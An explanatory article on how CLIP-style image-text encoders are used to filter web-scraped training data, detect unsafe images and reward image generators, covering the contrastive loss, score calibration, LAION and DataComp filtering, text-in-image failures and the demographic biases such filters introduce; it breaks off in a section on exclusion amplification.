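# CLIP-style encoders as data filters, safety detectors and reward models for image generation

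## How a contrastive encoder scores images and text

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in January 2021. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns text into a list of the same length. A short calculation on the two lists gives a score for how well the text fits the image. OpenAI built CLIP to study image recognition, but developers of image generators now use the score, or a small model trained on the lists, to help decide which web images enter a training set, which images count as unsafe, and which outputs a generator learns to produce more often.

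A neural network is a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers. During training, a program feeds it examples, measures its error with a formula called the loss, and shifts the numbers slightly to reduce that error. What a network learns to measure depends heavily on the loss, so CLIP's loss helps explain what its scores mean.

### Two encoders, one space

Each of CLIP's two networks is an encoder, and the list of numbers that it produces is an embedding. An embedding has 512 numbers in ViT-B/32, a small version of CLIP, and 768 in the larger ViT-L/14. A single one of these numbers usually means nothing that a person could name. What matters is direction: an embedding is a vector, an arrow in a space of many dimensions, and CLIP's similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the image's arrow and the text's arrow. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way,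 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For an image vector **x** and a text vector **y**,

$$\cos(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y}) = \frac{\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y}}{\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{y}\rVert}$$

where the top line multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line divides by their lengths.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes a training set of 400 million image-text pairs collected from the internet. The team searched for pairs whose text contained any of 500,000 queries and took up to 20,000 pairs per query. Nobody labelled the images for training; each caption is whatever text came with the image. The team first trained a network to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned slowly. Training on an easier task,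 picking which whole text belongs to which image, made learning about four times as efficient as predicting the caption's words in any order.

### The contrastive loss

The easier task works on a batch of N pairs at a time. The encoders embed all N images and all N texts, and the program computes the cosine of every image with every text, N × N numbers in all. N of these belong to true pairs and the rest to mismatches. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, write the loss compactly, with every vector already scaled to length 1 so that the dot product is the cosine:

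$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{t\,\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_j}} + \log\frac{e^{t\,\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{t\,\mathbf{x}_j\cdot\mathbf{y}_i}}\right)$$

The first fraction can be read as the probability that the model gives to the true caption of image *i* among all the captions in the batch, and the second as the probability that it gives to the true image of caption *i* among all the images. The loss falls as these probabilities rise.

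A larger factor *t* turns the same lead in cosine similarity into a larger lead in probability. *t* is the inverse of the temperature, which the model learns during training with its other parameters. Radford and colleagues started the temperature at 0.07, which makes *t* about 14, and capped *t* at 100 because training became unstable beyond that. Each batch held 32,768 pairs, so the model compared every correct caption with 32,767 others.

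The loss treats every other image-caption pairing in the batch as wrong, an assumption that Zhai and colleagues call "usually noisy and imperfect". If a batch contains two photographs of dogs in snow, the loss pushes each one away from the other's caption, even though that caption also fits.

### A worked example

Suppose that embeddings had three numbers instead of hundreds. The image encoder turns a photograph of a dog in snow into (1, 2, 2). The text encoder turns "a dog in the snow" into (7, 4, −4) and "a bowl of soup" into (6, 2, −3). The lengths of the three vectors are 3, 9 and 7, which gives these cosines:

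- Dog caption: (1×7 + 2×4 − 2×4) / (3×9) = 7/27 ≈ 0.26
- Soup caption: (1×6 + 2×2 − 2×3) / (3×7) = 4/21 ≈ 0.19

Both cosines are low. They correspond to angles of about 75 and 79 degrees, so neither caption's embedding points in nearly the same direction as the image's. This hardly matters for the loss. With *t* at its ceiling of 100, the first fraction in the formula is e^25.9 / (e^25.9 + e^19.0), or about 0.999, which leaves almost nothing for training to improve on this image. With *t* at its starting value of about 14, the same cosines give only 0.73.

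Adding 0.3 to both cosines, which makes them 0.56 and 0.49, does not change the probability, because the extra factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Likewise, adding a constant to every cosine in the batch does not change the loss. Changing the other caption does affect the probability. If "a husky on a white field", with a cosine of 0.25, replaces the soup caption, the probability of the dog caption at *t* = 100 drops from 0.999 to about 0.73, although its own cosine has not changed.

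### Why a cosine of 0.28 has no fixed meaning

CLIP's score is relative. *DataComp (2023)*, a benchmark for building image-text datasets, describes the training goal as maximising the similarity of true pairs "relative to unaligned pairs". The formula doesn't tie a given cosine to a particular degree of accuracy or quality, but the score works well for comparisons. To classify a photograph, Radford and colleagues embedded one caption for each possible category and chose the one with the highest score. This gave 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories of object, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images. Accuracy also depended on the captions' wording, rising by 1.3 points when "A photo of a" was added before the bare category name.

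The score is much harder to use as an absolute grade, because even good captions score well below 1. *Modest-Align (2025)* ran CLIP on four image-text datasets and found scores mostly between 0.20 and 0.40. The highest average, about 0.30, was for COCO, a collection of photographs with human-written captions. Scores are this low because of the "modality gap", which means that image and text embeddings sit in separate regions of the space. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics (2026)* attributes the gap to the loss, which lets training settle at a point where matching pairs score higher than mismatched ones, even though the image and text embeddings in each matching pair are still far apart.

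The scale of the scores also differs between encoders. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) reports that, for the same pool of scraped pairs, the cosine cutoff for the top 30% was 0.281 with CLIP ViT-B/32 and 0.243 with CLIP ViT-L/14. A score of 0.26 is therefore below the cutoff with the smaller model but above it with the larger one. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) points out that text-only encoders have the same problem. One threshold can keep most pairs under one model and few under another, because each model's scores fall within a different narrow range.

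The usual remedy is calibration, which fits a curve that converts the cosine to a meaningful scale. Tacheny fitted increasing curves for six text encoders, using sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. A single threshold then selected pairs of similar quality whichever encoder produced the score. However, the new scale depended on the ratings used to fit it and shifted on datasets whose raters had worked differently.

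For images, Gambetti and Han (2026), in *Human-Grounded Calibration for Long-Text Image-Text Congruence in Vision-Language Models*, tested a similar idea on four encoders with long descriptions. Applying an S-shaped curve to the raw cosine gave scores that tracked human judgements closely. In some set-ups, adding a trained layer between the encoder and the curve brought the scale nearer to the human one, but the scores then ranked captions less well and followed the human ratings less closely. The human check covered only 25 image-text pairs, with about 51 ratings each, and Gambetti and Han treat it as exploratory. Whatever the sample size, a curve that only rises cannot change the order of two pairs, so if the encoder scores the wrong caption higher, that caption will still score higher after calibration.

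### From score to decision

Developers turn the output of an encoder into a decision in three main ways.

A developer can filter image-text pairs by keeping those whose cosine similarity is above a chosen threshold. The open datasets LAION-5B and DataComp-1B were both built partly this way. Training shapes the scores only for comparison with each other, but a threshold uses each score as an absolute measure, so the result depends on the developer's choice of threshold as well as on the encoder.

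A developer can leave the encoder as it is and train a small model, called a **head**, to predict something else from the embedding. The simplest kind, a linear head, multiplies each number in the image's embedding by a weight and adds up the results, so it needs no caption. People supply the examples, such as photographs rated for beauty or labeled for nudity, and training finds the weights. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) used heads on CLIP embeddings to tag sexual and otherwise inappropriate images, and a linear head to pick out a subset of attractive pictures. A head can go wrong because the embedding leaves out information it needs, or because the raters were few, alike or careless, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

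**A target for optimisation.** The developer adjusts a generator so that its outputs score higher. In an early example with text, *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward (2022)* trained a captioning model to produce captions that CLIP scored highly. For image generators, the target may be the plain cosine, a beauty score from a head, or the output of a preference model, which learns from people's choices between images. Thresholds and heads are applied to existing images, but optimisation changes which images the generator produces, so the generator can drift towards any kind of image that the scorer overrates.

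The generators in question are mostly text-to-image diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each of many steps, steered by a text prompt, until a picture remains. Between the web crawl and the finished product, encoder scores can enter at four points:

| Stage | Decision | Usual route |
|---|---|---|
| Building the training set | Keep or drop a scraped image-text pair | Threshold on the cosine |
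| Sorting the training set | Tag unsafe images, select attractive ones | Head |
| Tuning the generator | Make some outputs more likely than others | Optimisation |
| Running the product | Show or block a finished image | Head or threshold |

The stages build on each other. The developers of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator, trained it on subsets of LAION-5B, among them the attractive one, as Schuhmann and colleagues describe. An image in that subset had already passed a cosine threshold and then a beauty head before the generator's training began. (Stable Diffusion also uses CLIP's text encoder to turn prompts into embeddings, but that use involves no score.)

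### What OpenAI said CLIP was for

OpenAI's *Model Card* for CLIP names AI researchers as the main intended users and puts every deployed use out of scope, commercial or not. OpenAI did not offer CLIP as a data filter, safety detector or reward model. The stated reason for excluding deployment is that CLIP's performance varies a good deal with the set of categories a user gives it, which makes untested deployment "currently potentially harmful". The card also restricts use to English and lists counting objects and distinguishing fine-grained categories among the model's weaknesses.

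Hong and colleagues argue that filtering a dataset counts as deployment, since the filter helps to build a deployed model. CLIP's model card also advises against undeployed uses unless the user has thoroughly tested the model for the task with a fixed set of categories. A filter for arbitrary web captions has no such set, so this advice probably applies even if a filter that runs once in a laboratory doesn't count as deployed. Despite the card's advice, CLIP is widely used. Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, counts about 6.4 million downloads a month for the ViT-L/14 version alone.

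### Later encoders

By 2025 and 2026 developers had stronger encoders to choose from. SigLIP 2, which Google DeepMind released in February 2025, is the most prominent; Xia and Liu (2026), in *CLIP → SigLIP 2*, a university lecture from September 2026, present it as the frontier counterpart to CLIP. It inherits a different loss from its 2023 predecessor, SigLIP. Zhai and colleagues dropped the contest within the batch and treated every image-text combination as a separate yes-or-no question, with the probability of a match given by

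$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(t\,\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y}+b)}}$$

where *b* is a second adjustable number. This looks like an absolute score, and it is a step closer to one. But *b* can absorb any shift in the scale: raise every cosine by 0.1, lower *b* by 0.1*t*, and the loss stays the same. The probability also reflects a training set-up with thousands of mismatches for every match, which is nothing like a typical filtering job. And the modality gap remains, as *BiCLIP (2026)* notes.

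*SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko et al., 2025) kept this loss and added further training tasks. The image encoder was also trained with a small text generator that captioned images and located the objects in them. Late in training, the encoder was given a partial or masked view of an image and trained to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself, which was given the full image. These tasks improve how well the encoder represents where things are in an image, which CLIP does poorly. The training data covered 109 languages, with 90% of the pairs from English web pages, and was filtered to reduce social bias. At one model size, SigLIP had linked random images with "men" rather than "women" more than 85% of the time, about 35.5 points above an even split. SigLIP 2 reduced that excess to 7.3 points.

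In *Meta CLIP 2*, Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025), from Meta and several universities, kept the loss unchanged and trained a model from scratch on image-text pairs from websites worldwide. For each language, they compiled a list of concepts from sources such as Wikipedia, matched captions against it, and reduced the share of the most common concepts so that rare ones were still represented. They also made the batch 2.3 times as large so that the added languages would not displace English examples. At the size of OpenAI's largest CLIP, the extra languages still lowered ImageNet accuracy from 79.5% to 78.8%. A bigger model reached 81.3%, compared with 80.5% for its English-only predecessor.

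Meta CLIP 2's developers deliberately avoided using an encoder to filter its data. Chuang and colleagues object that filtering a dataset with OpenAI's CLIP and training a new encoder on what is left resembles copying the old model, and relies on a selection of data that nobody outside OpenAI can fully trace.

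## Filtering web-scraped image-text pairs by similarity score

Most large public image-text datasets come from filtering by similarity score, according to *Data Filtering Networks* (Fang, Jose and colleagues, 2023). Meta CLIP 2's developers avoided this kind of filtering. Developers filter scraped pairs because the text often has little to do with the picture. It may be spam, boilerplate or a string of search keywords.

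### The LAION-5B pipeline

LAION, a non-profit research group, built LAION-5B from Common Crawl, a public archive that has stored copies of web pages since 2008. Schuhmann and colleagues describe the steps in this order:

1. A program went through the archive's metadata for HTML image tags and kept those with alt-text, the description that a web page supplies in case an image can't be displayed. Screen readers read alt-text aloud to blind users, and search engines use it to index pages.
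2. A language detector sorted each alt-text into English, another language or undetermined. The undetermined texts were mostly short, such as the names of products and places.
3. Roughly 300 cheap cloud machines downloaded the images, each working through 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes.
4. The team dropped texts of fewer than five characters, image files under 5 KB, and images that were redundant, very large or potentially malicious.
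5. CLIP ViT-B/32 scored the English pairs, and a multilingual version of it scored the rest. The team removed English pairs with a cosine below 0.28 and all other pairs below 0.26.

Most of the removals came in the last step, which cut about 90% of some 50 billion pairs and left 5.85 billion: 2.32 billion in English, 2.26 billion in more than 100 other languages and 1.27 billion in an undetermined language. The correct caption in the dog example above would have failed a threshold of 0.26.

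LAION used the small ViT-B/32 because OpenAI had not yet released its larger CLIP models when the work began, and kept using it for consistency. The published metadata includes each pair's cosine similarity, along with scores for sexual content and watermarks. Users can therefore apply a stricter cutoff, but they would have to go back to Common Crawl to apply a looser one.

### Where the cutoffs came from

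Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) report that they chose a cutoff of 0.3 for the group's earlier dataset, *LAION-400M*, by looking at examples. *DataComp* made it possible to measure how such choices affect the trained model. Its organisers fixed the training code and the amount of computation, so that only the dataset varied. Participants pick a subset of a shared pool, train a CLIP model on it from scratch, and test the model on 38 classification and retrieval tasks.

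The largest pool holds 12.8 billion pairs from Common Crawl. It is a raw pool, meaning the scraped pairs before the similarity filter, but the organisers had already removed unsafe text, unsafe images and near-copies of test images, and had blurred faces. They identified the unsafe images with a classifier head on CLIP embeddings.

Every model at a given scale trains on the same number of examples, counting repeats, so a smaller dataset is repeated more often. At the largest scale, training uses each pair once if the dataset is the whole pool, and three or four times if it is 30% of the pool. Of the cutoffs the organisers tried, keeping roughly the top 30% of pairs by CLIP score worked best. Looser cutoffs let in more mismatched pairs, and stricter ones left too few distinct images. Among random subsets, larger ones produced better models, so the benefit of filtering came from which pairs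 it kept, not from shrinking the dataset.

With ViT-L/14, the top 30% corresponds to the cosine of 0.243 mentioned earlier. These are *DataComp*'s results at the largest scale, as scores out of 100:

| Training set | Pairs | ImageNet | Retrieval | Average of 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 12.8 billion | 72.3 | 56.9 | 62.1 |
| LAION's rule (English, cosine above 0.28) | 1.3 billion | 75.5 | 62.0 | 63.6 |
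| Top 30% by ViT-L/14 score | 3.8 billion | 76.4 | 58.8 | 65.0 |
| Top 30%, and similar to ImageNet images | 1.4 billion | 79.2 | 60.8 | 66.3 |

Filtering helped at every scale, but least at the largest. Keeping the highest-scoring 30% of pairs raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.7 points for a pool of 128 million, 11.9 points for 1.28 billion and 4.1 points for 12.8 billion. The best filter depends on the task. LAION's stricter rule gave the best retrieval score, which measures how well a model matches images with captions.

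The bottom row is DataComp-1B, the benchmark's own released dataset. To build it, the organisers grouped the pool's images into 100,000 clusters by their CLIP embeddings and kept only the clusters closest to ImageNet's training images. This extra step added 2.8 points on ImageNet but only 1.3 points to the average, which is unsurprising because the images were chosen for their likeness to ImageNet. In *Sieve*, Mahmoud, Elhoushi and colleagues (2023) argue that choosing data this way encourages overfitting to the test and may not carry over to new tasks.

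None of the 38 tasks involves generating an image. The 30% figure is the best setting for training another CLIP model to recognise things, but it may not be the best for training an image generator. The filter also removes a larger share of some groups' pictures than of others', which average accuracy doesn't measure.

### A better classifier can be a worse filter

Fang and colleagues used CLIP models of varying quality to filter DataComp's pool of 128 million pairs, then trained a new model on each filtered set. A filter's ImageNet accuracy did not predict the accuracy of the model trained on its selection. One filter did about as well as OpenAI's models despite having 30% lower ImageNet accuracy. Repeatedly training a new encoder on filtered data and using it as the next filter therefore may not keep improving the data, even if each encoder is more accurate than the last.

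The quality of the filter's training data mattered much more. In a second experiment, the team started with 10 million pairs from Conceptual 12M, a web dataset with relatively clean captions, and gradually replaced them with unfiltered pairs from Common Crawl, training a filter on each mixture. The filters' accuracy on ImageNet declined steadily as the share of unfiltered pairs rose, but even a small share was enough to make the datasets they selected only slightly better than unfiltered data.

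A plausible reason is that classifying an image only requires ranking captions for that image, whereas a filter has to rank unrelated pairs, which the contrastive loss never compares directly. A model trained on many mismatched pairs also learns to give similar mismatches a high score, which is how Mahmoud and colleagues explain some of CLIP's errors.

A small filter model trained on clean data can outperform a much larger one. Fang and colleagues trained a ViT-B/32 only on Conceptual 12M and used it to select data at the 128-million scale. Training on that data gave 28.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 27.3% for the top 30% of DataComp as ranked by OpenAI's ViT-L/14. The group also tried other kinds of filter, such as a classifier that separates clean images from ordinary web images without reading the caption, but these all did worse.

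The best filter in "Data Filtering Networks" started from OpenAI's CLIP weights and was trained further on 357 million pairs with human-checked captions, then on COCO, Flickr30k (another set of photographs with human-written captions) and ImageNet. The dataset DFN-2B is the 15% of the 12.8-billion-pair pool that this filter scored highest. A ViT-L/14 trained on DFN-2B reached 81.4% on ImageNet, 2.2 points above one trained on DataComp-1B, but its average over all 38 tasks was only 0.6 points higher. Part of the ImageNet gain probably comes from training the filter on ImageNet. In smaller-scale tests, the final training on COCO, Flickr30k and ImageNet raised ImageNet accuracy from 62.4% to 67.8% and the average from 55.0 to 56.0.

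### Captions printed in the picture

An image can match its caption because it shows what the caption describes, or because the caption's words are written on it. A book cover with its title as alt-text is a typical match of the second kind. CLIP gives such pairs high scores, and *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023) measured how common they are in LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B.

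The team ran a text-recognition model over nearly two billion images. It found writing in 54.6% of them, and about a third of all images contained at least one word that also appeared in the caption. Allowing for small reading errors, about 30% of all caption words appeared in the matching image. Among the 5% of pairs with the highest CLIP scores, images dominated by text were the most common kind.

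To test whether text in the images raised the score, Lin and colleagues painted over it, filling each patch from the surrounding pixels, and scored the pairs again with ViT-B/32. The mean cosine similarity fell from 0.336 to 0.297. As a control, they painted over patches shaped like the text regions of other images, which lowered the mean only to 0.326. Most of the drop therefore came from losing the words rather than from damage to the picture. However, some images scored higher after an irrelevant watermark or logo was removed.

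It is harder to say how much of this text got into LAION because of the filter and how much was on the web anyway. In Conceptual 12M, which was cleaned with rules and no CLIP model, 37.1% of images contain writing and about 17% of caption words are printed in the picture. That suggests the CLIP filter raises the share of such text a good deal, but the two datasets differ in other ways too. Unfiltered web data also appear to be enough to teach a model to match text. Lin and colleagues rendered single words on blank backgrounds and measured each model's cosine similarity between the picture and the word. The average was 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP, 0.338 for a model trained on an unfiltered DataComp pool of 1.28 billion pairs, and 0.368 for a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B.

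Pairs whose images contain writing are poor training data for recognising objects. A small CLIP model trained on 12 million LAION pairs reached 31.4% accuracy on ImageNet when Lin and colleagues picked the pairs at random, 37.0% when they used only images without writing, and 12.9% when every image had writing on it. They also sorted pairs by how far the CLIP score fell when the writing was removed. The group with the largest falls had a mean score of 0.376 and produced a model with 0.6% accuracy, while the group whose scores rose had a mean of 0.319 and produced a model with 12.3% accuracy. The higher-scoring group was much worse training data, contrary to the assumption behind filtering by a score cutoff.

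However, removing every image that contains text would be too crude. When the same team trained a model to answer questions about images, text-heavy data made it better at questions that require reading and slightly worse at the others. An image generator that must draw legible shop signs might well need some of these pairs.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *T-MARS*, looked for a way to keep useful pairs whose images contain text. They first sorted 500 LAION pairs by hand. In 20.7%, the text in the image was the only thing that matched the caption. In another 19.1%, both the text and the scene matched, as with a wine bottle labelled "vintage" and captioned "vintage wine". Only 3.7% were mismatches, so by their count text-only matches were a far more common problem in LAION than the mismatches the filter is meant to remove.

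The method finds text in an image, fills those areas with the average colour of the surrounding pixels, and computes the CLIP score between the masked image and the original caption. It then drops the lower-scoring half of the pairs and trains on the original, unmasked images of the rest. On the 500 hand-sorted pairs, it removed 95 of the 103 text-only images and kept 46 of the 96 in which both the text and the scene matched the caption. It also removed 76 of the 234 text-free images that matched their captions, because it still relied on CLIP to score them.

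On DataComp's pool of 128 million pairs, the method reached 33.0% on ImageNet, against 27.3% for the top 30% by ordinary CLIP score. Combining it with a second filter raised accuracy to 33.8%, which gives the paper's headline gain of 6.5 points. Maini and colleagues also tested 64 million LAION pairs that had already passed LAION's cutoff. Filtering these again by CLIP score did not help. A model trained on the top-scoring half got 20.1% on ImageNet, against 20.4% for one trained on all 64 million. Masking the text before scoring gave 25.8%.

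### False keeps and false rejections

Errors also occur when the image contains no writing. Mahmoud and colleagues show a photograph of a living room with a large window and a couch, whose alt-text is "The Best Places to Stay in Kaikoura, New Zealand". CLIP scores the pair at 0.30, enough to pass LAION-5B's English cutoff. A picture of what looks like a construction site, with alt-text about an evacuation and a road closure, scores 0.31. A photograph of an indoor swimming pool with the accurate alt-text "A view of the interior pool" scores 0.23, below every cutoff described so far. Their other false rejections include a correctly labelled picture of the Great Sphinx of Giza.

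The swimming pool is more clearly a mistake than the living room. Whether the living room is an error depends on the caption's purpose. The room may well be in Kaikoura, which would make the text true, but the text describes nothing a viewer could see. That makes it nearly useless for training a model to connect words with visible things.

Sieve, the method that the team proposes, avoids comparing the image with the alt-text directly. A captioning model, trained on 14 million relatively clean pairs, writes several captions for the image. The program strips phrases such as "a photo of" from these captions and from the alt-text, because two sentences that both begin that way look misleadingly alike. A text-only encoder then compares each generated caption with the alt-text, and the best match becomes the pair's score:

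$$s(I,T)=\max_{j}\ \cos\big(S(G_j),\,S(T)\big)$$

Here *T* is the alt-text, *G*₁, *G*₂ and so on are the captions generated for image *I*, and *S* is the text encoder. The living room gets 0.12 on this scale. (The number isn't comparable with a CLIP score.)

On the pool of 128 million pairs, Sieve alone beat the CLIP score by 1.8 points on the 38-task average. Rescaling both scores to run from 0 to 1 and averaging them increased the gain over the CLIP score to 2.6 points. On the pool ten times larger, the combination gained 1.7 points. These differences are too large to be chance, because *The Devil is in the Details* (2023) trained at least ten models on each version of its data and found that the average typically varied by about 0.3 points from run to run. The combination beats either score alone, which suggests that the two make partly different mistakes. For example, a captioner trained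 on everyday photographs may write "a large stone statue" where CLIP recognises a named monument.

### Balancing and rewriting captions

A developer can also select pairs without scoring the image. OpenAI did something like this for CLIP's own training set, using text queries with a cap on the number of pairs per query, but published few details. *Demystifying CLIP Data* (Xu, Xie et al., 2023) reconstructed the procedure as MetaCLIP, the forerunner of Meta CLIP 2.

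A list of 500,000 entries combined terms from WordNet, a dictionary database, with common words, word pairs that tend to occur together, and titles of much-read articles from English Wikipedia. A program then searched for these entries in the alt-text of image-text pairs from Common Crawl. About half of the English pairs contained at least one entry, which left 1.6 billion pairs with an average of 3.5 matches each. Some 16,000 entries, about 3% of the list, accounted for 94.5% of the matches, while 114,000 entries matched nothing.

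The next step evens this out. For each entry *e* that matches *n*ₑ texts, the program sets a probability of min(1, *t*/*n*ₑ), with *t* = 20,000. It makes a separate random draw for every entry in a caption and keeps the pair if any draw succeeds, so the chance of keeping a pair is

$$P(\text{keep}) = 1-\prod_{e}\left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{t}{n_e}\right)\right)$$

The word "photo" occurs in 54 million of the texts and "of" in 120 million. A caption that matches only these two entries has about a 1 in 1,900 chance of being kept. If it also contains a term with fewer than 20,000 matches, the program always keeps it. The program therefore removes most vague captions and keeps those that mention rare subjects.

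Xu and colleagues compared datasets of 400 million pairs by training the same ViT-B/32 on each for the same number of steps. ImageNet accuracy was 57.4% with random English pairs, 60.8% with pairs whose text matched a list of entries, and 65.5% when the matches were also balanced across entries. OpenAI's own data gave 63.4%, and LAION-400M, which was filtered with CLIP, gave 60.0%. Balanced matching therefore beat the CLIP filter by more than five points without using the images. Anyone can also read the list of entries and dispute its contents, whereas a filter's criteria are hidden in a network's weights.

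The results are closer at larger sizes. A ViT-L/14 trained on 2.5 billion MetaCLIP pairs reached 79.2%, the same as DataComp-1B and below DFN-2B, though the underlying pools differed.

However, a caption full of rare words may still not match its image. *DINOv2 Meets Text* (2024) raises this objection and balances the images as well, by clustering them by appearance and sampling across the clusters. *MicroCLIP* (2026), an encoder for microscope images, still uses the original rule, but applies it to combinations of cell type and cell structure, with a limit of 5,000 instead of 20,000.

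Another option is to keep the image and replace the text. *Improving CLIP Training with Language Rewrites* (2023) uses a language model to reword captions, guided by examples from COCO, where each photograph has five human captions and any two can serve as the original and the rewrite. Rewording adds variety but can't correct a wrong caption, whereas a captioning model can because it works from the image. Mahmoud and colleagues report that when earlier work replaced alt-text with generated captions, the benefit levelled off at scale because the captions were much less varied than what people write on the web. A generated caption of the Kaikoura photograph would mention the couch but omit New Zealand.

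### Filtering in 2025 and 2026

Datasets filtered with the CLIP cutoff remain in use despite the criticism. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, names the LAION family as the most common source of data for community reproductions of CLIP. Anyone who uses those datasets is using pairs selected by the 2021 model, even if they run no filter themselves.

New datasets also use the score. *VLURes* (2025), a benchmark of image and text understanding in English, Japanese, Swahili and Urdu, pairs articles with images using CLIP ViT-L/14. It discards any image that doesn't reach a cosine similarity of 0.15 with at least one sentence of the article, then keeps the highest-scoring image. The cutoff is far below DataComp's 0.243 for the same encoder, but it matters less because the final choice depends on comparing images for one article, which is much closer to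 what the contrastive loss trains a model to do. Both works concern encoders and image understanding, and neither is evidence of how companies filter data for their newest image generators.

The most recent approach is to have an AI agent design the filter. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, a coding agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.7 model, DataComp's smallest task, which is to choose a training set from 12.8 million pairs. The agent could inspect the data, write a selection script, submit the result for training and testing, read the scores and try again, ten times per session. Over three sessions, it beat the strongest baseline, which keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest ViT-L/14 scores, by what the team calls a "notable margin" on the 38-task average.

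That baseline is not hard to beat. Maini and colleagues had already beaten it at the same scale in 2023, averaging 17.9 against 16.4 in their runs. The agent also had an advantage over a fixed rule, because it saw its test scores after each attempt and the team counted the best attempt of each session. In the study's main experiments, on data for teaching a model to follow instructions about images, agents without detailed guidance mostly adjusted proportions and length limits and seldom tried a different kind of method. They did better when the team required them to find and adapt a published method at every step.

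A filter that works well on the smallest pool may not work well on a larger one. *DataComp* reports that rankings of filters at different scales correlate at between 0.71 and 0.90, which is high, but some rankings can still reverse. Adding the ImageNet-similarity step to the CLIP filter lowered ImageNet accuracy from 5.1% to 3.9% on the smallest pool, which has 12.8 million image-text pairs, but raised it on each of the three larger pools.

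## Which people, languages and sources the similarity filter removes

DataComp's cutoff keeps 30% of image-text pairs overall, but the share varies considerably with the people pictured, the language of the caption and the source website. Some of this variation may be legitimate, because some captions fit their images better than others, but some probably comes from CLIP itself. Radford and colleagues warned in 2021 that training on "unfiltered and uncurated" web pairs had taught the model many social biases.

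### Social associations in CLIP

OpenAI measured some of these biases soon after releasing the model. In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) had ViT-L/14 pick the best-fitting description for each of 10,000 photographs from FairFace, a set of face images labelled by race, gender and age. Fourteen of the descriptions named a race and a gender. The team added seven more as a test: "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person".

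CLIP assigned one of the four non-human labels to 4.9% of all the photographs, but to 14.4% of those showing Black people and no more than 8% of those showing any other racial group. It assigned a crime label to 16.5% of the photographs of men and 9.8% of those of women. By race, the crime-label rates were highest for White faces (24.9%) and Indian faces (24.4%), compared with 16.4% for Black faces and 1.3% for East Asian faces.

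These rates depend heavily on which labels are provided. CLIP gave a non-human or crime label to 29.5% of people aged 10 to 19. When Agarwal and colleagues added the label "child", the figure fell to 14.7%.

A filter, however, scores the one caption that a web page supplies rather than choosing between labels. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, showed how CLIP's associations might matter there too. They wrote two captions for a photograph of Eileen Collins, who piloted a space shuttle in 1995. The one describing a portrait of an astronaut with the American flag scored 0.28, and the one describing "a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit" with the flag scored 0.31. Under LAION-400M's cutoff of 0.3, only the housewife caption would get through. Similarly, for a portrait of Barack Obama, a caption repeating the false claim that he was born in Kenya passed the cutoff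 and a factual one failed.

Of the two astronaut captions, the demeaning one also mentions Collins's smile and orange jumpsuit, both visible in the photograph, and this extra detail might raise the score on its own. Birhane and colleagues offer the examples as corner cases that are easy to produce. Only a count of real pairs can show how often such cases occur among web captions.

### The audit of DataComp's pool

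Hong and colleagues ran DataComp's ViT-L/14 filter on DataComp's smallest pool, keeping 3.84 million of 12.8 million pairs. They compared pass rates, the share of each group's pairs that the filter kept. Because the pool comes with no information about the people in it, they had to infer the groups from the caption, the face or the web address.

The simplest method was to search captions for identity words. Captions with "gay", "lesbian", "bisexual", "transgender" or "homosexual" passed the filter less often than captions with other identity words. Earlier researchers had found the same pattern in C4, a large text dataset whose creators removed pages containing words on a blocklist. The pattern is more surprising in CLIP filtering, since nobody trained CLIP to detect offensive text.

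Captions that mention "woman" or "women" passed the filter 61% of the time, twice the overall rate. Language may explain part of the difference, because the search words are English and English captions pass more often, at 48%. Hong and colleagues discarded their results for "black" and "white" after finding that these words mostly described clothes.

Hong and colleagues then compared, for each common word, the pass rate of captions that also contained a word such as "she" or "woman" with that of captions that also contained a word such as "he" or "man". "Queen", "girl" and "Asian" were among the words with the largest advantage for women, while "technology", "career" and "person" were among those with the largest advantage for men. They read this as the filter favouring stereotypical pairs, which may well be right. But "Texas" and "comfortable" were also on the men's list, and the 20 biggest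 gaps from a long list of words will always include some chance results.

The team ran Amazon Rekognition, a commercial face-analysis service, on 100,000 randomly chosen images. It found faces in about 18,000 of them, and the team analysed the roughly 11,000 with exactly one face. The pass rate was 3.8 percentage points higher for images that Rekognition labelled male than for those it labelled female. Among the youngest faces, however, female ones were both more common and more likely to pass. Above the age of 20 this reversed. Women in their sixties, for example, were rarer than men of the same age and less likely to pass.

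### Exclusion amplification

Hong and colleagues call this pattern exclusion amplification: the filter removes a larger share of the groups that the raw pool already under-represents. The effect on the balance between two groups is a simple multiplication. If the raw pool has *M* male-labelled and *F* female-labelled faces, with pass rates *p*ₘ and *p*f, then after filtering

$$\frac{\text{male}}{\text{female}}=\frac{M}{F}\times\frac{p_m}{p_f}$$

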